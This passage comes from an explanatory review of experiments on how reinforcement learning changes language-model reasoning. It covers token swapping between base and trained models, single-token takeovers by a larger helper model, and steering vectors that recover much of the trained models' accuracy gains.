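The smooth curves also suggest that no single token is decisive. SimpleRL's accuracy fell from 25.5% to about 8% with 29 inserted base tokens. A drop of that size would occur if each token had a 4% chance of ruining a solution that would otherwise succeed, since about 31% of those solutions would survive. To a human reader, many of the inserted tokens would seem interchangeable with the ones they replaced. Some of the gain may therefore come from wording that happens to lead the model to better continuations, rather than from anything a person would call a plan.

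Meng and colleagues also tried to use their finding in training. Giving extra weight to the tokens whose probabilities were changing most raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 42.5% to 45.1%. But giving extra weight to the tokens changing *least* raised it to 44.9%, so this experiment does not show that favoring the most-changed tokens works better.

### Rare answers and likely answers

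A smaller model gave similar results. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then generated answers with the base model, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain, which puts accuracy at about 18.4%.

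They compared token swapping with power sampling, which had nearly matched reinforcement learning in *Reasoning with Sampling* without any training. Power sampling favours whole answers that are already likely under the base model. If one answer is twice as likely as another, raising the probabilities to the fourth power makes it 16 times as likely. Power sampling fell well short of token swapping on these problems, and on MATH problems for three pairs of models.

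This is evidence against the simplest version of sharpening, in which reinforcement learning only exaggerates the base model's preferences. It does not rule out sharpening in the broader sense, because reinforcement learning can make a rare correct solution more common, whereas power sampling would usually make it rarer.

In one of the study's examples, from AIME 2025, a small choice decides the answer. The task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives two families of solutions, with 67 and 51 members. The base model misses that the families overlap. The trained model checks for this, finds that (0, 0) belongs to both, and gets 117 instead of 118. The base model with swapped tokens makes the same check. The approaches are otherwise the same, so the gain here comes from an extra check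 rather than a new method.

### One-token takeovers by a larger model

Shen, Sheng and colleagues, whose 43-word planning vocabulary came up earlier, ran a similar experiment with a stronger helper model. Qwen3-0.6B-Base wrote the solutions, and the comparison model was Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model about thirteen times as large. About 8% of the tokens accounted for the salient disagreement between the two models. The strongest disagreements clustered about 5% of the way into an answer, and their rate had fallen nearly to normal by 20%.

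Of the tokens that the keyword method can classify, planning words made up 1.89% overall but 14.13% among the 1% with the most disagreement. About six in seven of the classifiable tokens in that 1% were still execution tokens.

The measure of disagreement also favours planning words such as "so" and "but". Shen and colleagues used cross-entropy, which is high when the base model is uncertain, even if the other model agrees with it. If both models are split evenly between "so" and "but", the score is 0.69, whereas it is 0 if both are certain of the same digit.

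In the intervention, the 8B model took over for a single token whenever disagreement was unusually high, both overall and compared with the previous 64 tokens. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Who writes the answer | Share written by the 8B model | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B base model | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Takeovers at random positions | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
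| 8B model writes the beginning | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| Takeovers at high disagreement | 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| Takeovers at high disagreement | 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Takeovers where the base model is uncertain | 8% | 65.8% | 87.2% |
| 0.6B reasoning model | 0% | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| 8B reasoning model | 100% | 78.1% | 87.3% |

Position matters, since 4% of well-placed tokens helped more than 25% placed at random or at the beginning. But the best rule in the table calls the helper whenever the base model is uncertain, regardless of disagreement. It worked better, with fewer tokens, than calling the helper at 13% of positions chosen by disagreement. Shen and colleagues present this rule as a substitute that needs less compute, but its results suggest that disagreement is not the best guide to the decisions that matter.

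These gains cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone. The helper differs from the base model in size, pretraining and later training, and it can contribute knowledge that no 0.6B model has. That would also explain how the mixture could beat the reasoning model of that size. A second experiment removed the size difference by pairing Llama-3.1-8B with an 8B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. When the helper took over at about 20% of positions, accuracy rose from 4.6% to 55.4%, compared with 64.8% for the helper alone. At 3% of positions, accuracy reached only 12.0%. The need for more takeovers fits the finding by Meng and colleagues that imitation changes more positions than reinforcement learning does, though the weaker base model could also explain it.

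Shen and colleagues argue that base models fail mainly at planning and can handle the routine work, but one of their own examples doesn't fit this claim neatly. In a football problem, team A scores 4 goals in the first half and team B scores 2. In the second half, B scores 4 times its first-half total and A scores a quarter of what B scores, so the correct total is 4 + 2 + 8 + 2 = 16. The base model took a quarter of B's *first-half* goals and wrote 4 + 2 + 1/2 + 8 = 13.5. It had misread the problem and also added wrongly, since that sum is 14.5. With takeovers, tokens such as "Hmm" and "Wait" led it to reread the sentence and find the right answer. Among the takeover tokens that the keyword method could classify, a third were planning words and two-thirds were execution words.

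### Steering with vectors

In a steering experiment, the base model generates every token while researchers push its activations in a chosen direction. They usually find this direction by averaging a model's activations over passages that show some behaviour and subtracting its average over all passages. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), the steering vector would be (2, −1), though real vectors have thousands of components.

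Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, computed steering vectors for models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Adding the backtracking vector during generation made the models abandon their current approach more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often. Vectors for expressing uncertainty and testing examples worked similarly. A behaviour that looks like a complex decision can therefore depend on a single direction in the activations.

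The same team then tested whether vectors can make a *base* model reason, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). The revised version of the study proceeds in three steps:

1. **Find the behaviours.** The researchers collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning and averaged each trained model's activations over every sentence. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, sorted the sentences into a few categories, and a language model named them. One model's 15 categories included "Stepwise Analysis" and "Listing Given Data".
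2. **Train the vectors.** The base model read the trained model's text. At positions where it would have written a different token, the researchers adjusted a vector for each category until the base model became more likely to write the trained model's token. A second small network learned how strongly to apply each vector.
3. **Steer the base model.** The trained model reads along as the base model writes. At selected positions where the two disagree, the trained model's activations determine the category, and the program adds that category's vector to the base model's activations.

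The first step doesn't use a fixed word list. The categories seem to describe something real, because a person who labelled the same 15 groups without seeing the automatic names agreed fully or partly with 14 of them.

The four models trained only by reinforcement learning were Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, built directly on Qwen2.5 base models. Steering recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models, averaged over these four models and three sets of mathematics problems. For four models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the average was about 8%. The table shows some of the results on MATH500.

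| Trained model | How it was trained | Base model | Steered base model | Trained model | Difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
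| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

To explain the contrast, Venhoff and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, because it rewards the model's own outputs, while imitation can force a model to copy procedures it lacks. The comparison at 32B is a good one because all three trained models share a base model and reach similar accuracy.

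Another possible explanation, which the researchers partly acknowledge, is that their method captures some changes better than others. A handful of vectors applied at a few positions can reproduce a small, regular change more easily than a widespread one, and imitation changes much more of the text. Low recovery would then reflect the size of the change rather than whether the procedures were new.

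Control experiments with ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B show that the vectors contribute to the improvement. The full method recovered about 77% of the difference on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the category at random lowered this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions reduced accuracy below the level without steering. Steering at random positions eliminated the benefit for the small model and lowered the recovery to 28% for the large one.

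### What steering the base model leaves open

The base model's prompt may account for much of the 76%. The researchers gave the base model only the question, so that any reasoning would come from the vectors, but they told the trained models to reason step by step. With this bare prompt, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5% on GSM8K, and steering raised its score to 95.5%. In the first version of the study, with a different set-up, the same base model scored 92.6% without steering. A better prompt may therefore have some of the same effect as the vectors. A fair test would measure how much steering adds when the base model already has its best prompt.

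The categories are also less strategic than the phrase "learning when to reason" suggests. With ORZ-32B on MATH500, the largest category, "Performing Calculations", made up 37% of the steered positions. With ORZ-0.5B, "Algebraic Manipulation Steps" and "Answer Declarations" together made up 64%. Wang and colleagues would count most of this as execution. Steering a small model to calculate and then state its answer could raise its score considerably without changing how it approaches a problem.

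Steering can also make a model start over. In one example, the model must find the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The steered model first gets 1, writes that this seems too low, and tries particular values. With a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, it reaches the correct answer, 17. Its output doesn't explain the choice of values or prove that 17 is the maximum. The steering vectors prompted the second attempt, but the idea of trying these values came from the base model, perhaps from similar problems in its training data.

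The trained model also has a large role in these results, because it supplied the text used to train the vectors and selects a category at each steered position. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) avoids this by training steering vectors directly with reinforcement learning while leaving the base model's parameters unchanged. On standard mathematics benchmarks, the steered models matched the accuracy of models whose parameters had all been trained.

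A steering vector that is the same at every position cannot specify when to calculate and when to check. Any timing has to come from how the base model's existing computations respond to the vector. If a constant vector is enough, the base model must already have much of the ability to perform these steps and to time them. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies existing skills, but note that other tasks may need more capacity than the vectors provide.

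Some of these vectors have simple effects. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found that a vector in the last layer worked mainly by making the answer more likely to open with words such as "To" and "Step". A person could get a similar effect by writing the first word for the model. The vector in the second-to-last layer favoured words that describe a process and symbols that structure the text.

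### A backtracking direction the base model already had

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking. They generated reasoning traces with a Llama model fine-tuned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and used a language model to mark where it backtracked. They then ran the traces through both the fine-tuned model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a steering vector from each model's activations. To capture what leads up to backtracking, they used activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before it began, usually at the start of the previous sentence.

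The vector from the base model made the trained model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, about as effectively as the trained model's own vector. Neither vector had this effect on the base model. The researchers conclude that the base model already represents something relevant to backtracking and that training connected this representation to backtracking itself. The vector did not simply make "wait" more likely as the next word, so it seems to represent something more abstract, but they could not identify what. It was often active when no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive.

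The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Some similarity is expected because the trained model started from the base model and both vectors come from the same passages. The effect on behaviour is therefore stronger evidence than the cosine similarity.

This experiment covers only one model and concerns imitation rather than reinforcement learning. It also limits the claim that base models already know how to reason, because a base model can have a representation that precedes backtracking and still not backtrack when researchers activate it. Venhoff and colleagues found a matching result with the same two Llama models: steering recovered almost nothing on MATH500 and slightly lowered accuracy on the other two test sets.

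### Better timing or a new strategy

These results fit the view that a base model can already carry out most steps and that reinforcement learning teaches it when to use them. They also fit the view that a strategy consists of choosing what to do next, so that changing a few choices can produce a new strategy. The number of changed tokens therefore does not measure how much the strategy changed. For example, exchanging *a* and *x* in DeepSeek's square-root problem might appear in a swap experiment as one or two changed tokens, followed by algebra that the base model can do.

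Meng and colleagues found that, at positions with high divergence, the trained model's most probable token was nearly always one that was already plausible under the base model. It was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's most probable tokens at these positions, and almost none of SimpleRL's, had a probability below 1% in the base model.

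A sequence of plausible choices can still be very improbable. If the base model had a 30% chance of making each of SimpleRL's 38 choices, it would make all of them about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The model does not need that exact sequence to solve these problems, since it already succeeds in about 8% of attempts without help. But the calculation shows why familiar tokens, which both sharpening and recombination would produce, are weak evidence that the whole solution was familiar.

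To distinguish new strategies from recombined skills, researchers could limit token swaps to problems that the base model never solves in thousands of attempts, and separately test whether it can do the steps involved. Average accuracy on AIME combines these problems with ones the base model occasionally solves, where a few swaps may only make an existing solution more reliable.

A similar experiment could test HICRA's assumption that the decisive choices lie in stock phrases used for planning. Researchers could insert the trained model's tokens only where they belong to a listed phrase, and compare the gain with that from inserting an equal number of its other tokens where the models disagree just as strongly.
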